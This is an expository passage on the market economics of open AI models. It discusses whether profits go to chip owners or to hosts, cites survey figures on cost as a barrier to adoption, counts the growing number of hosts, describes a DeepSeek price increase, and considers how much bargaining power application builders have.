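### Where the profits go

If open models do take profits from closed developers, the money may go to the owners of chips instead of the public. Hosts that compete to sell the same model push its price down towards the cost of running it, and much of that cost is chip rental. *From Ideas to Actions* (2026) classified companies that run models for others and judged eight of them profitable. Five were large cloud companies that sold this service as a small part of a much larger business, and none of the eight was an independent company that mainly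 ran models. Some of the figures are estimates, and the cloud companies' profits may come from their other services.

Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers also suggests that cost limits the use of open models more than quality does. The most common obstacle, named by 27%, was the cost of infrastructure or compute, while 17% said the models were not good enough.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts that competition will prevent compute owners from keeping the profits. It compares the future market to an electricity grid, with many providers, prices near cost and most of the value going to users. But hardly anyone builds a second set of power lines, so governments often regulate what grid owners charge rather than relying on competition.

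Hosts face plenty of competition. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 hosts in November 2024 and 90 in December 2025. But many of them, including Together and Fireworks, rent their chips, so the count overstates the number of independent owners of compute. Competition can reduce the hosts' margins while the companies that own most of the chips raise the rent for all of them.

In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output token prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla calls the first list-price increase for an open model. Customers could avoid the increase by moving to another host if DeepSeek only wanted more profit, but if compute had become more expensive, other hosts would eventually have to charge more too.

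The *International AI Safety Report* finds that open models affect competition differently at different layers of the market. Companies that build applications probably gain the most, especially those that compete with their own model supplier. *The Inference Bottleneck* notes that such a supplier can hurt them by giving them slower or less reliable service, without cutting them off or raising its price. The supplier gains less from doing this when they can switch models cheaply. An open model can therefore give the maker of a coding assistant more bargaining power over a model developer, but switching to it can make the maker more dependent on whoever owns the chips.
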